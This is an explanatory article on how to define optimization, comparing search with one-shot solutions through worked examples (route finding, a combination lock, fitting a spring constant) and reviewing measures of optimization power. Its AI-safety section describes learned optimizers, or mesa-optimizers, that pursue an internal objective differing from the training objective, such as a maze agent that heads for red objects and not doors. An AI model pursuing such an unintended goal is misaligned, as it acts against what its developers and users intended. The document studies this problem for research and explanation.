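# Defining Optimization by Selection: Search, One-Shot Solutions and Agency

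## What it means to define optimization by selection

Optimization, in mathematics and engineering, means finding the option that does best by some standard, such as the shortest path or the cheapest design. Researchers in AI safety and in the theory of agents (systems that act in pursuit of goals) use the word more broadly, for whatever lets some systems push the world towards particular outcomes. *Optimization*, an undated wiki page by the research group Dovetail, describes it as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states, and notes that different researchers define it differently. Under one family of definitions, a system optimizes when it selects a good option from a space of options. These definitions face a problem because some systems reach equally good results without comparing options.

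A driver wants the quickest route to a railway station. She traces five routes on a map, estimates how long each would take and drives the one with the lowest estimate. The routes open to her make up the search space, the set of options from which a result comes. Travel time is the objective, the rule that ranks the options. She is searching, because she generates several candidates and evaluates them before choosing one. If she knows the city well enough to do this in her head, her memory of its streets and traffic serves as an internal model, a part of a system that represents how the system's surroundings behave and that the system uses to choose its output.

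The same driver doesn't need to search in a city with a regular grid, where every block takes equally long to drive. She lives at 4th Avenue and 22nd Street, and the station is at 9th Avenue and 30th Street. It is five blocks away in one direction and eight in the other, so any route that never doubles back has the minimum length of thirteen blocks. There are 1,287 such routes, but she doesn't compare them. She drives along her street to 9th Avenue, turns, and continues to 30th Street. This is a one-shot direct solution, an answer computed from the structure of the problem without comparing candidates. Her rule is also a policy, because it gives an action for each situation, in this case whether to turn or go straight at each crossing. She still relies on an internal model, since she knows that the streets form a grid and where the station is on it, so having a model is not the same as searching.

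A selection-based definition clearly covers the driver with the map. Disagreements begin over whether it should also cover the driver on the grid, who does just as well.

### Generating and testing

The idea that solving a problem means selecting among candidates is nearly as old as AI research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave it a general form in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), their Turing Award lecture. They held that stating a problem means supplying a test that recognizes solutions and a generator that produces candidates, and that solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test.

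It is not always possible to generate a solution straight away, because someone who can recognize a solution may not know how to construct one. In chess, a simple test identifies checkmate, but Newell and Simon knew of no procedure that produces only winning moves. Players and programs therefore generate possible moves and evaluate them with approximate and often mistaken measures.

From this they drew what they called the heuristic search hypothesis. A physical symbol system, their term for a machine that stores and transforms symbols (they counted people as well as computers), solves problems "by generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". They presented this as a generalization from twenty years of building programs, not as a derivation from other premises. They thought such systems must search because a real system can try only a few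 of the candidates open to it, so it shows intelligence by trying likely solutions early. This requires some detectable pattern in the search space. If the solutions are scattered at random, one system can do better than another only by luck.

Newell and Simon's lecture also discusses problems that need hardly any search, such as solving AX + B = CX + D for X. One could generate numbers and substitute them for X until one fits, but they would not call this intelligent. A better generator compares the equation with the form that a solution must have, X = E, and removes the differences. It subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, then divides by (A − C), and arrives at X = (D − B)/(A − C) without considering any wrong answers.

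Newell and Simon nonetheless classed this as search. A search tree in which every node has *b* branches has *b* to the power *d* nodes at depth *d*, and the tree for the equation has *b* = 1. They granted that the example might seem "pathological". Their sense of "search" was wide enough to include successive expressions along a single path, even though none of them competes with another. They also use the word inconsistently. Elsewhere in the lecture they describe tree-search techniques as methods for cases where too little knowledge or structure is available "to permit search to be avoided entirely", which implies that a system can sometimes avoid it. They contrast linear programming (finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints), where the work may be long but every step leads towards the solution, with problems such as scheduling, where branching can seldom be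 avoided.

Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure the amount of intelligence. Chess programs of the time grew search trees that could reach a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred branches. Newell and Simon attributed much of a master's skill to a store of about 50,000 patterns, each of which suggests suitable moves when the master recognizes it.

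Newell and Simon also described a problem in which a change of viewpoint makes search unnecessary. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a checkerboard, and the question is whether 31 tiles, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying every arrangement would take practically forever. But the missing corners have the same colour, and every tile covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. Newell and Simon praise this solution but add that perhaps the solver has only moved the search from the space of coverings to the space of ways to represent the problem. One can argue similarly about almost any system that answers without comparing options, by pointing to a designer or a training process that did the comparing earlier. This argument preserves the idea that selection lies behind every good answer, but it no longer describes what the system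 itself does when it answers.

Later writers have defined "search" both more narrowly and more broadly. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) defines it as a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one, and treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. By that standard the equation solver does not search. John Wentworth, another writer on AI safety, objected in the discussion under Vendrov's post that search is any general method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. He pointed out that skilled human problem-solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and little of it on inspecting particular solutions. Vendrov agreed about the humans and concluded that their reasoning is "not very search-like". They disagree only about what to call this behaviour,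 but the choice of definition affects which systems an argument about "search" covers.

### Three questions in one word

Three texts set the terms of the later debate. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky measured optimization by how small a share of possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that internally search for options scoring high on an objective represented inside them. Abram Demski replied in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the word covers two clusters of processes. Selection processes generate explicit options, evaluate them and keep the best, while control processes steer along a single path and cannot try the alternatives. The question was still open in 2021, when Evan Hubinger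 told the podcast AXRP that optimization is notoriously difficult to define and called the 2019 definition very mechanistic.

Part of the difficulty is that "optimizer" conflates three questions: how good the result is, what process produced it, and whether the system has a goal. A system can produce a good result without searching or having a goal. Suppose an engineer loads the driver's chosen route into a driverless shuttle as a fixed list of turns. The shuttle reaches the station as soon as she would, so the results are equally good, but it compares no routes because she has already done so. It also doesn't have the station as a goal in any useful sense. If roadworks close a street, the shuttle has no alternative route, whereas the driver takes her next-best one. A system can also have a goal without searching. The driver on the grid compares no routes, but she still wants to get to the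 station.

This ambiguity came up in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. One reader observed that a program could now play provably correct checkers, and took the argument to imply that checkers requires no optimization power, since the solution follows as mechanically as water running downhill. Another objected that a known solution may still have taken optimization to produce. The first reader was thinking of the process that runs during a game, and the second of the process that found the solution. Yudkowsky's measure depends on neither process, only on how rare such a good outcome would be without optimization. He does touch on process when he discusses Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, noting that the programmers did their work once, while the machine had to optimize every game afresh.

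*Comparison of terms related to agency*, an undated page on Issa Rice's wiki, gives a longer list of separable tests. They include whether a system searches through a list of potential answers, whether it has an explicit model of the world, whether it hits a small target and whether some optimization process produced it. According to one entry, an observer may be able to describe a system as choosing the action with the highest score, but that description doesn't specify how the system arrives at the action, which may involve search or something closer to control.

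The word "direct" also has two opposite uses in this literature. In Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), "direct optimization" means working out the best response when a new situation arises. The classic example is a program that unrolls a tree of possible moves and picks the best. Millidge contrasts this with amortised optimization, in which training fits a mapping from problems to solutions, so that each new answer takes only one pass through the mapping and little compute. A taxi driver who can name a route as soon as she hears the address, after twenty years of driving the city, has an amortised solution. But Millidge also writes that such a mapping goes "directly" from the input to the solution. Vendrov likewise says that Gauss–Jordan elimination, a textbook method for solving simultaneous linear equations, computes the answer directly, without evaluating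 any possibilities. The driver comparing routes on her map is thus "direct" in Millidge's main sense, while the driver on the grid is "direct" in Vendrov's. "Run-time search" is a less ambiguous name for Millidge's main sense.

### Why the answer matters in AI safety

Dovetail's *Defining optimization* attributes the danger of powerful AI systems to their ability to strongly optimize their environment. A definition that excludes some strong optimizers may therefore fail to cover some dangerous systems.

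The worry comes from Hubinger and colleagues' work on learned optimizers, which they named mesa-optimizers: trained models that themselves run an optimization process. Training keeps a model because it scores well on the training objective. If the model searches, it uses its own objective, which no programmer specified and which may match the training objective only on the training data. In their toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that has learned to seek doors behaves the same there as one that has learned to seek red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that seeks red things competently navigates to the red objects instead of the doors.

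The same authors gave a reason to expect that training would produce models that search. Let P be the optimization power of the training process, counted in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Let N be the number of different situations that the model will face, each of which demands a policy of its own. The model spends x bits at run time on whatever situation it is in, and training must spend f(x) bits to build a model that can do so. Training spreads the remainder over all N situations, so each situation receives a total of

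(P − f(x))/N + x.

As N grows, the share that comes from training shrinks, while the run-time share does not. If each bit of run-time optimization required ten bits from training, for instance, run-time optimization would be worthwhile once N exceeded ten. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. The result depends largely on the assumption that no two situations share a policy, whereas on a task like the grid city one rule works for every address.

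Vendrov disputes the expectation itself, arguing that search takes computation and memory that a model could use to run a better policy. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error, and it works with fixed amounts of both resources. He allows for exceptions, such as randomized mazes with few regularities to exploit. His conclusion also covers only search, so training might still favour control or some other kind of goal-directed behaviour. If he is right, training could produce very capable models that do not meet the definition that the argument about learned objectives depends on.

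Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a footnote. They say that their real concern is optimization towards some coherent but unsafe objective, and that they assume search is enough to make coherent objectives likely, though it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Demski raised the same issue, arguing that a system might optimize powerfully for something without any internal selection. He thought the result might be severe misalignment, though he did not expect it to come about through an explicitly planned betrayal.

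One way to close the gap is to stop requiring search. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the failure by behaviour: in a changed environment, the agent earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. This covers the agent in the maze whether or not it compares paths. But it gives up the older definition's reason to expect the agent to keep pursuing the same objective in unfamiliar surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues expected this of a model that searches because such a model computes its actions from its objective. Millidge points out that with an amortised solution, behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings depends entirely on how the learned mapping generalizes. An agent that walks to the red object in one strange maze may be seeking red objects, or it may have a mapping that happens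 to lead there and would lead somewhere else in the next maze.

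## Opening a combination lock: measuring how small a target was hit

A combination lock with four dials has 10,000 possible codes, and only one opens it. Someone who sets the dials at random opens it about once in 10,000 attempts, so an open lock suggests that something other than chance opened it. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* quantifies this intuition.

The calculation needs two inputs. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a way to measure how large a set of outcomes is, and when there are finitely many, counting them will do. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

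optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

The size of the target can be measured in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good as that, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

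The outcomes are the 10,000 settings of the lock's dials. The person at the lock prefers the setting that opens it and is indifferent between all the others. Opening the lock scores −log₂(1/10,000), or about 13.3 bits, and leaving it closed scores 0.

### A search, a note and a lucky guess

Suppose three people open identical locks. Anna tries one code after another until hers opens, Ben reads the code from a note, and Carla guesses and happens to be right. All three score 13.3 bits, although only Anna searched, because the score depends only on the result.

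Some readers thought this a serious defect. One of them, commenting on Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), compared an easy problem with a hard one. The easy problem is to find the number that gives a required total when added to another number. The hard one is to find the true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true, and no known method always does this quickly. One can choose the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and then both solutions earn the same score. Another reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, suggested using "power" for what an observer can see from outside and "effort" for the computation that a particular searcher uses.

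A third complaint was that exhaustive search would always get the maximum score. Armstrong answered that limits on time and memory already affect the score, because a system that runs out of either achieves nothing. If Anna has one minute and tries a code every two seconds, she can try only 30 codes and will almost certainly fail to open the lock and score 0, while Ben still scores 13.3.

Luck is easier to account for, by averaging over the outcomes an action might lead to. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines an action's optimization power as the average score of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Carla's guess had one chance in 10,000 of scoring 13.3 bits, so its average score was about 0.001 bits. The average was nearly 13.3 bits for Ben, who read the note, and also for Anna's search if she had all day. The average score therefore distinguishes Ben from Carla but still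 not from Anna.

### Continuous outcomes and a baseline

Counting fails when the outcomes form a continuum, such as the points on a dartboard. The general version replaces the count with a baseline, a probability distribution *p* that describes what would happen without optimization. The score of an outcome *x* is then the negative logarithm of the baseline probability of doing at least as well:

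OP(x) = −log₂ ∫ p(y) dy, taken over all outcomes *y* at least as good as *x*.

Suppose the baseline is a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a round board with a radius of 20 cm. If a dart lands 2.5 cm from the centre, only 1/64 of the board's area is at least as close, so the throw counts as 6 bits of optimization.

Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprised an observer would be by an outcome this good if no optimization process were present. On this reading, a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence that such a process exists. One commenter objected that the evidence also depends on what an optimizer would have done. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries.

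### Where the ordering comes from

The formula doesn't supply the preference ordering. Suppose the lock is closed and its dials read 7303. If the ordering puts "open" at the top, this outcome scores 0. If it puts "dials at 7303" at the top, the same outcome scores 13.3 bits. Any object gets the maximum score under an ordering written to fit it.

Yudkowsky raised this problem himself. If someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string, he asks, how could an observer know that no mind wanted exactly that string? He answers that a hypothesis about what a mind wants must shorten the description of what happens by more bits than it takes to state the hypothesis. Specifying one string of 30 flips takes 30 bits, and assuming that a mind wanted that string saves only those 30 bits in describing the flips, so there is no net saving. By contrast, "Ben wants these locks open and can open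 them" is a short hypothesis that saves 13.3 bits on every further lock he comes to, or 133 bits over ten locks.

He adds a second condition, that no better description leaves out optimization. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" predicts everything that "it wants to land heads" does. Talk of goals becomes useful when an observer can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it. These conditions exclude the made-up orderings, but they depend on what the observer can predict. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to describe humans as having goals, because it could model their brains as mechanisms.

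### The baseline problem

Opening the lock scored 13.3 bits because the calculation treated all 10,000 settings as equally likely. Other baselines are just as reasonable and give different scores. If the baseline is a lock that nobody touches, the chance of it opening is practically zero, and the score grows without limit as that chance shrinks. If the baseline is a thief who knows that the code is the day and month of somebody's birthday, there are 366 candidates and the score falls to about 8.5 bits. Yudkowsky noticed the same effect in how people judge machines. They give a machine little credit for a solution that a person finds obvious, no matter how hard a chimpanzee would find it.

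A summary reposted in *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power* describes the baseline as the world without the optimization process. Alex Altair, in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), could not work out what this meant. It might mean that the matter that makes up the optimizer is gone, or that it is there but not acting, in which case "not acting" has to be defined. He found it easier to imagine the absence of an AI program in a box than the absence of evolution or a forest fire.

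One commenter proposed setting the zero point by replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. This has the advantage of separating optimization power from physical power, so that a man in a prison cell doesn't count as less intelligent because he has fewer options. Altair replied that noise is often destructive. A car with random inputs jerks around and hits things, while a car with no ability sits still, and he thought the still car was the better zero point.

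The argument resumed under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, over a robot that tidies a room. If the room would be tidy without the robot with probability 1/2048, the robot's success is worth 11 bits. A critic held that someone who knows the robot will succeed has no uncertainty left, so the 11 bits ought to disappear. The reply was that they measure the difference between the actual room and a fixed counterfactual one, and that an experiment can estimate it: set up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without. (The baseline for a controller, such as a guidance system, is counterfactual in the same way.)

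That works for a robot because the experimenter can take it out of the room. A reader of the sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), quoted a harder case from *Meaning & Agency* (2023). A friend is driving you to the airport through streets you don't know. The natural baseline is a driver who turns at random at every junction, but you expect to arrive because you know your friend is heading for the airport. To construct the baseline, you have to ignore your friend's competence and keep everything else you believe, which you can do only if you have already identified the agent. The measure is therefore much less useful for finding an optimizer than for checking a suspected one.

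### How much better is better?

Armstrong's own criticism was that the score measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better. Such an AI, he wrote, "is not one to fear". One reply was that this results from the problem, not from a flaw in the measure. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to get one of them, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

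That supports using the score as a measure of difficulty, but using ranks also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three equally likely outcomes whose utilities are 0, 3 and 4. Utility measures how much an agent values an outcome, on a scale chosen so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. The example is like choosing among three closed boxes that hold 0, 3 and 4 coins, where each coin is worth one unit of utility. The baseline is picking a box at random.

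| Choice | Expected utility | Average rank-based score |
|---|---|---|
| The 3-coin box for certain | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| Any of the three boxes at random | 2.33 | 0.72 bits |
| An even chance of the 4-coin box or the empty one | 2 | 0.79 bits |

The two columns put the choices in opposite orders. Getting the 4-coin box scores 1.58 bits and getting the 3-coin box scores 0.58, although the boxes differ by a single coin. So the rank-based measure gives its highest score to a gamble that yields fewer coins, on average, than picking at random.

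*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looked for a measure that uses utilities and still comes out in bits. The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so changing them shouldn't change the score. One attempt measures utility from the worst outcome and calculates the fraction of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score then depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome can't happen. The post claims that adding a terrible but impossible outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but by its own formula the score moves towards Yudkowsky's, rising from 0.81 to almost 1.58 bits for the 4-coin box. The objection still holds, because an impossible outcome changes the score.

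Another candidate came from John Wentworth, who showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the real outcomes in a particular code. The code is designed for a probability distribution, built from the utilities, in which better outcomes are exponentially more likely. But each bit saved is just one unit of utility, so rewriting the utilities of the boxes as 0, 6 and 8 doubles every difference in bits.

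*Optimisation Measures* explains why these attempts kept failing. It sets six requirements for a score. The score should vary continuously, not depend on the unit of utility or on the zero point, be zero when expected utility is unchanged, and rise whenever expected utility rises. The score of a gamble should also be the weighted average of the scores of its parts. The post proves that a measure meets all six only if it is the expected value of a rescaled utility function, so such a measure adds little to expected utility.

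Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the requirement about averages. It measures shifts in probability away from the baseline using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. An action's score is the smallest shift that would produce an expected utility at least as high. With the boxes, choosing the empty box with probability 1/6, the 3-coin box with probability 1/3 and the 4-coin box with probability 1/2 gives an average of 3 coins. This is the smallest shift from one third each that gives that average, and it measures 0.14 bits, so taking the 3-coin box for certain scores 0.14 bits. The gamble scores slightly below zero, as it should if the aim is to credit only improvements.

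Not everyone shares that aim. A commenter described someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or, for less money, rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. Any measure that follows expected utility scores the job higher, though the robbery may well be harder. The respondent conceded that this was reasonable, and said that the opposite intuition was to credit only useful optimization. Yudkowsky's score is closer to a measure of difficulty, so opening the lock scores 13.3 bits whatever is behind it.

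### Optimization as movement up an ordering

In a 2012 post, Altair tried to define optimization through changes in expected utility. He later concluded that looking for a utility-based measure was a mistake. By 2023, in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he was arguing that optimization needs only an ordering of states, and occurs when a system's state moves up that ordering over time. Utilities belong to agents, which need them to choose between gambles. Natural selection produces mutations, some of which die out, without having to weigh a 70% chance of one result against a 60% chance of another.

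On this account, the bits measure how much optimization has happened but do not define it, just as length measures an object without defining it. The account also does not require separating an optimizer from its surroundings. *Order-theoretic optimization*, an undated page that sets out the same approach, counts a ball rolling down a hill as optimizing. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) gives the example of two gases mixing in a container. The mixing moves the container up an ordering by entropy, although no part of the container is responsible.

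The 2024 post then argues that an ordering of states is not enough to compare optimizers. It considers one agent that achieves the best state or the third best with equal probability, and another that achieves the second best with probability 0.99 and otherwise the fourth. The ordering doesn't determine which is the stronger optimizer. Ranks can be converted into bits using a baseline, but the result depends on the baseline chosen. If there are four equally likely states, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. If the baseline gives the two best states 10% each and the others 40% each, the first averages 2.03 bits and the second 2.30. Once the states have numerical values, agents are compared by how well they maximize expected value, which the ordering was meant to avoid.

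The score also depends on when the state is measured. If Ben opens the lock, takes what he came for and locks it again, he scores 13.3 bits while the lock is open and 0 after he locks it. One response to the 2024 post was that only the later state matters, and that if an agent cares about having done something, its memory of doing it is part of that state. On this view, the ordering used to score Ben must also rank states by whether he has what he came for.

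### Formal work in 2026

Recent papers keep the baseline and the externally supplied target. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a mathematical map that takes an optimizing power *k*, a function that assigns values to states, and an initial distribution over states, and returns a new distribution. When *k* is zero, the distribution doesn't change. As *k* grows without limit, the probability concentrates on high-value states and the expected value approaches its maximum. Power is an input to this definition, whereas Yudkowsky calculates it from the result, but the definition is equally compatible with Ben's note and Anna's search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) sets the baseline over policies instead of outcomes. The baseline is a uniform distribution, and optimization pressure is a parameter that controls how far behaviour may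 depart from it.

The measure most similar to the 2008 one is "rare-valid lift", which the preprint *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) proposes as a measure of intelligence. It uses a set of outcomes that are valid by the standards of the domain and have a small baseline probability δ. If the system raises their probability to P, the lift is (P − δ)/δ. With random dial settings as the baseline, Ben raises the probability of an open lock from 1/10,000 to 1, a lift of 9,999. Adding one to the lift and taking the base-2 logarithm again gives 13.3 bits. Guessing at random has a lift of zero. The test of validity replaces the preference ordering and also comes from outside the measure, since validity might mean physical possibility in one domain and factual consistency in another.

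Unlike Yudkowsky, Chattopadhyay also draws a conclusion about what is inside the system. He proves that the lift available to a system, as calculated within its own simulation of the world, is at most (α − 1)Φ. Here Φ is the share of the rare valid outcomes that the simulation correctly identifies, and α is the largest factor by which the system can multiply the probability of any outcome it has identified. A system whose simulation misses the target therefore can't achieve a high lift. But the proof relies heavily on the assumption that the system never raises the probability of valid outcomes that its simulation has missed. Ben satisfies this assumption because he knows the code before he touches the dials. Anna doesn't know the code until the lock opens, yet with enough time she is as sure to open it as he is. The theorem covers her only if her simulation counts as having identified the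 open lock without identifying the code.

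## Fitting a line: comparing candidates or solving the equation

An open lock gets the same score whether someone searched for the code or read it from a note. But someone already knew the code in the note, so this example is a poor test of whether a system can find a good answer without selecting one. Fitting a line to data is a better test, because you can start from the same data and either compare candidate lines or solve an equation.

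A student hangs weights on a spring. One kilogram stretches it by 2 cm and two kilograms stretch it by 5 cm. She assumes that the stretch y is proportional to the load x, so that y = wx, and she wants the best value of w. No value fits both readings, since the first requires 2 and the second 2.5. She therefore measures the misfit by adding up the squared differences between the readings and the predictions:

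(2 − w)² + (5 − 2w)² = 5w² − 24w + 29.

This squared error is her objective, and lower is better. Her search space is the set of values that w could take.

### Three ways to find w

She could calculate the error at nine evenly spaced values of w from 0 to 4. The error is 1 at w = 2, 0.25 at 2.5 and 2 at 3, and it is larger at the other six values, so she picks 2.5. A finer grid would get her closer to the true minimum but would take more calculations.

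She could instead use gradient descent. The derivative of the error, 10w − 24, measures how steeply the error rises or falls at a given w. She starts at w = 0, where the derivative is −24, multiplies it by a step size of 0.05 and subtracts the result from w, which gives 1.2. The next two steps give 1.8 and 2.1. Each step halves the distance to the answer, and after ten steps w is within about 0.002 of it.

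Or she could solve for the minimum. At the bottom of the error curve the derivative is zero, so 10w − 24 = 0 and w = 2.4. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this flat point must be the minimum. This gives her the exact answer without evaluating any candidates.

The second and third methods can be nearly the same. If she sets the step size to 0.1, gradient descent reaches 2.4 in one step from any starting point, because w − 0.1(10w − 24) = 2.4 whatever w is. The step size that does this is one divided by the second derivative, which is 10 here. If she knows this, she has in effect solved the equation. Vendrov mentioned this limiting case when discussing his own post, remarking that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action.

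### What a selection definition covers

The grid is selection in every sense, since the student lists the options, evaluates them and keeps the best. Gradient descent is a less obvious case because it produces explicit values of w but never calculates the error at any of them, and it keeps the latest value without comparing it with the others. Demski still puts it firmly among selection processes in *Selection vs Control*. He allows the feedback to be imperfect, and he thinks a method that only considers small changes to its last guess is searching a shorter list.

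Solving the equation does not meet the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. It has the explicit objective that the definition requires, but it involves no search. Yet it scores highest on Yudkowsky's measure. If the baseline is a value of w drawn at random between 0 and 4, the grid's answer of 2.5 scores 4.3 bits, because only a twentieth of the range is at least as good. Gradient descent scores 2.7 bits after three steps and gains one bit with each further step. The exact answer's score is limited only by the precision of the arithmetic.

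A commenter under Demski's post raised this kind of case in reply to another participant, who had suggested that search inside a system is a special case of a system moving reliably towards a target, assuming the search converges. The commenter objected that an internal optimizer need not be iterative. A program can take in a convex function (one whose curve never bends downwards), differentiate it and solve algebraically for the point where the derivative is zero, without making a series of improving guesses. The commenter made the same objection to Alex Flint's definition of optimization, under which a system moves from a larger set of states into a smaller one.

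Demski's own tests conflict when applied to such a program. It resembles a selection process in that only the final output matters and nothing it does along the way makes any option better or worse. But it doesn't try options and get feedback on them. Demski considers what happens to a search as each evaluation takes more resources. In the limit, it has to output one possibility without checking any, perhaps using some information about the objective, such as its source code. He says that it has then become purely a control process. The student's formula for the error is the same kind of information, so by this test she is controlling something, although she has nothing to steer. Demski offered these tests as attempts to draw the distinction and was not fully satisfied with any of them.

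A coauthor of *Risks from Learned Optimization* defended the focus on selection in the same discussion, arguing with fairly low confidence that a system that searches should keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas a controller may stop working. If that is right, it applies equally to the equation solver, because solving the new equation gives the best w for whatever readings the student takes at these two loads. So the property that made selection seem important doesn't require comparing candidates.

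### Counting candidates or counting problems

Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed about a larger version of the same case. Suppose the student suspects that she positioned her ruler wrongly, so that every reading is off by the same unknown amount b. A line can now pass through both readings, and she can find it by solving w + b = 2 and 2w + b = 5. Gauss–Jordan elimination subtracts multiples of one equation from another until each contains a single unknown. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves w = 3, and subtracting w = 3 from the first leaves b = −1. The same procedure works with many more unknowns.

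In the discussion under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov placed programs on a scale. Depth-first search, which follows each branch of a tree to its end before trying the next, is near one end, and a thermostat is at the other. He counted gradient descent and A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, as central examples of search because they typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems. Gauss–Jordan elimination evaluates no candidates, and he thought it "quite strange" to call it a search algorithm.

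Wentworth also counted gradient descent as search, but his reason was that it takes in an objective from a very broad class and returns a point that scores well on it. He argued that it does almost none of its work by evaluating consequences directly, and relies on gradients instead. He called listing actions and evaluating each one brute force, a very inefficient kind of search. Vendrov replied that Wentworth's account of search described any optimization process, including Gauss–Jordan elimination. Wentworth accepted that he used "search" and a narrow sense of "optimization" almost as synonyms. Vendrov considered search only one part of optimization, and said he would use Demski's term "selection" in future.

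The student never needed the error itself, so her calculation supports Wentworth's description of gradient descent. Vendrov said he would not call a program very search-like if it took five steps of gradient descent through a space of a billion parameters and then acted. Those steps would contribute only a tiny fraction of the optimization, compared with whatever had set up the starting point and the error signal. Applying his criterion therefore requires estimating how much of a good result came from the candidates and how much came from the preparation, as well as counting the candidates.

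Wentworth soon developed his view in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), where he called any such broad problem-solving method general-purpose search. We can tell whether the method has done its job by evaluating the consequences of the plan it returns, but the method itself does not have to work by evaluating plans.

His example is someone who plans a trip to the grocery store without generating complete trips and comparing them. Her calendar is full and there are plenty of stores, so she first looks for a free slot, preferably just before she goes home so that frozen food won't melt. Then she picks a store near wherever she will be. She temporarily ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains and uses its solution to narrow down the full one. This is called problem relaxation, and it also works in a maze.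 Without the walls, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and its length is a useful guide to which passages to try first.

Such a process is also retargetable, meaning one can give it a different goal without rebuilding it. A program that finds a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can also find one to Sacramento, so it can call itself to solve parts of the longer journey. Wentworth expected training to favour this kind of search. Vendrov conceded that the argument had made him substantially more inclined to expect this too, though he still rejected the older argument from compactness.

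Leon Lang, commenting on the post, suspected that generating and testing was still happening, but hidden. A shopper who asks a computer which stores are open doesn't compare stores, but the computer may have to search a whole database to answer her. Wentworth replied that generating and testing is fine for small subproblems but scales very badly as a problem gains dimensions, so most of the work is breaking the large problem into small ones. On this view, a search may include some comparing but owe little of its success to it.

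Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, thought the definition was too broad because it seemed to include using matrix inversion to find a least-squares solution, which is the student's third method written for many unknowns. Sourbut considered this method a powerful heuristic and reserved "search" for processes that weigh proposals. In the earlier discussion, someone had objected that Wentworth's description would cover even a lookup table. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems.

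To see how well this answer works, suppose the spring's manufacturer prints a table of the best w for every pair of whole-centimetre readings from 0 to 9, taken at one and two kilograms. The student looks up 2 and 5 and finds 2.4.

| Method | Candidates evaluated | Problems it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-value grid | 9 | Any objective she can calculate, to the nearest grid value |
| Gradient descent | One per step | Any objective with a derivative, though it may settle in a minimum that is only local |
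| Setting the derivative to zero | None | Any objective whose derivative gives an equation she can solve |
| Printed table | None | 100 pairs of readings |

Grouping the methods by how many candidates they compare separates the first two from the equation and the table, although of those last two only the equation gives the best w, 2.5, for readings of 2.3 and 5.1 cm. If we group them instead by how many problems they can solve, the equation joins the first two and the table is excluded, but only because it is small. A table for readings to a thousandth of a centimetre would have 100 million entries and cover every measurement she is likely to make at those loads, yet she would still only be looking up an answer.

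The formula w = (y₁ + 2y₂)/5, where y₁ and y₂ are the two readings, produces every entry in both tables. It is very short, but it works only for loads of one and two kilograms, so it is narrower than the method that produced it. Wentworth's criterion doesn't clearly classify the formula, because he doesn't specify how broad a range has to be. *Searching for Search*, a later post on what neural networks might learn, says that trying to describe the general class of computation makes it clear that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

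Vendrov's criterion concerns what a program spends its computation on, which matters for his argument that there is little reason for training to favor many evaluations. Wentworth's concerns whether the program can take a new objective and produce a good answer for it. A program can meet either criterion without meeting the other. A routine that compares nine values of w for this one spring evaluates candidates but is not general, while Gauss–Jordan elimination handles any solvable set of linear equations without comparing candidates.

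### Where the selecting went

If the manufacturer of the printed table tried hundreds of values of w for each pair of readings and printed the best one, the table stores the results of a search. The psychologist Donald Campbell held that all knowledge that lets us skip trial and error came from earlier trial and error.

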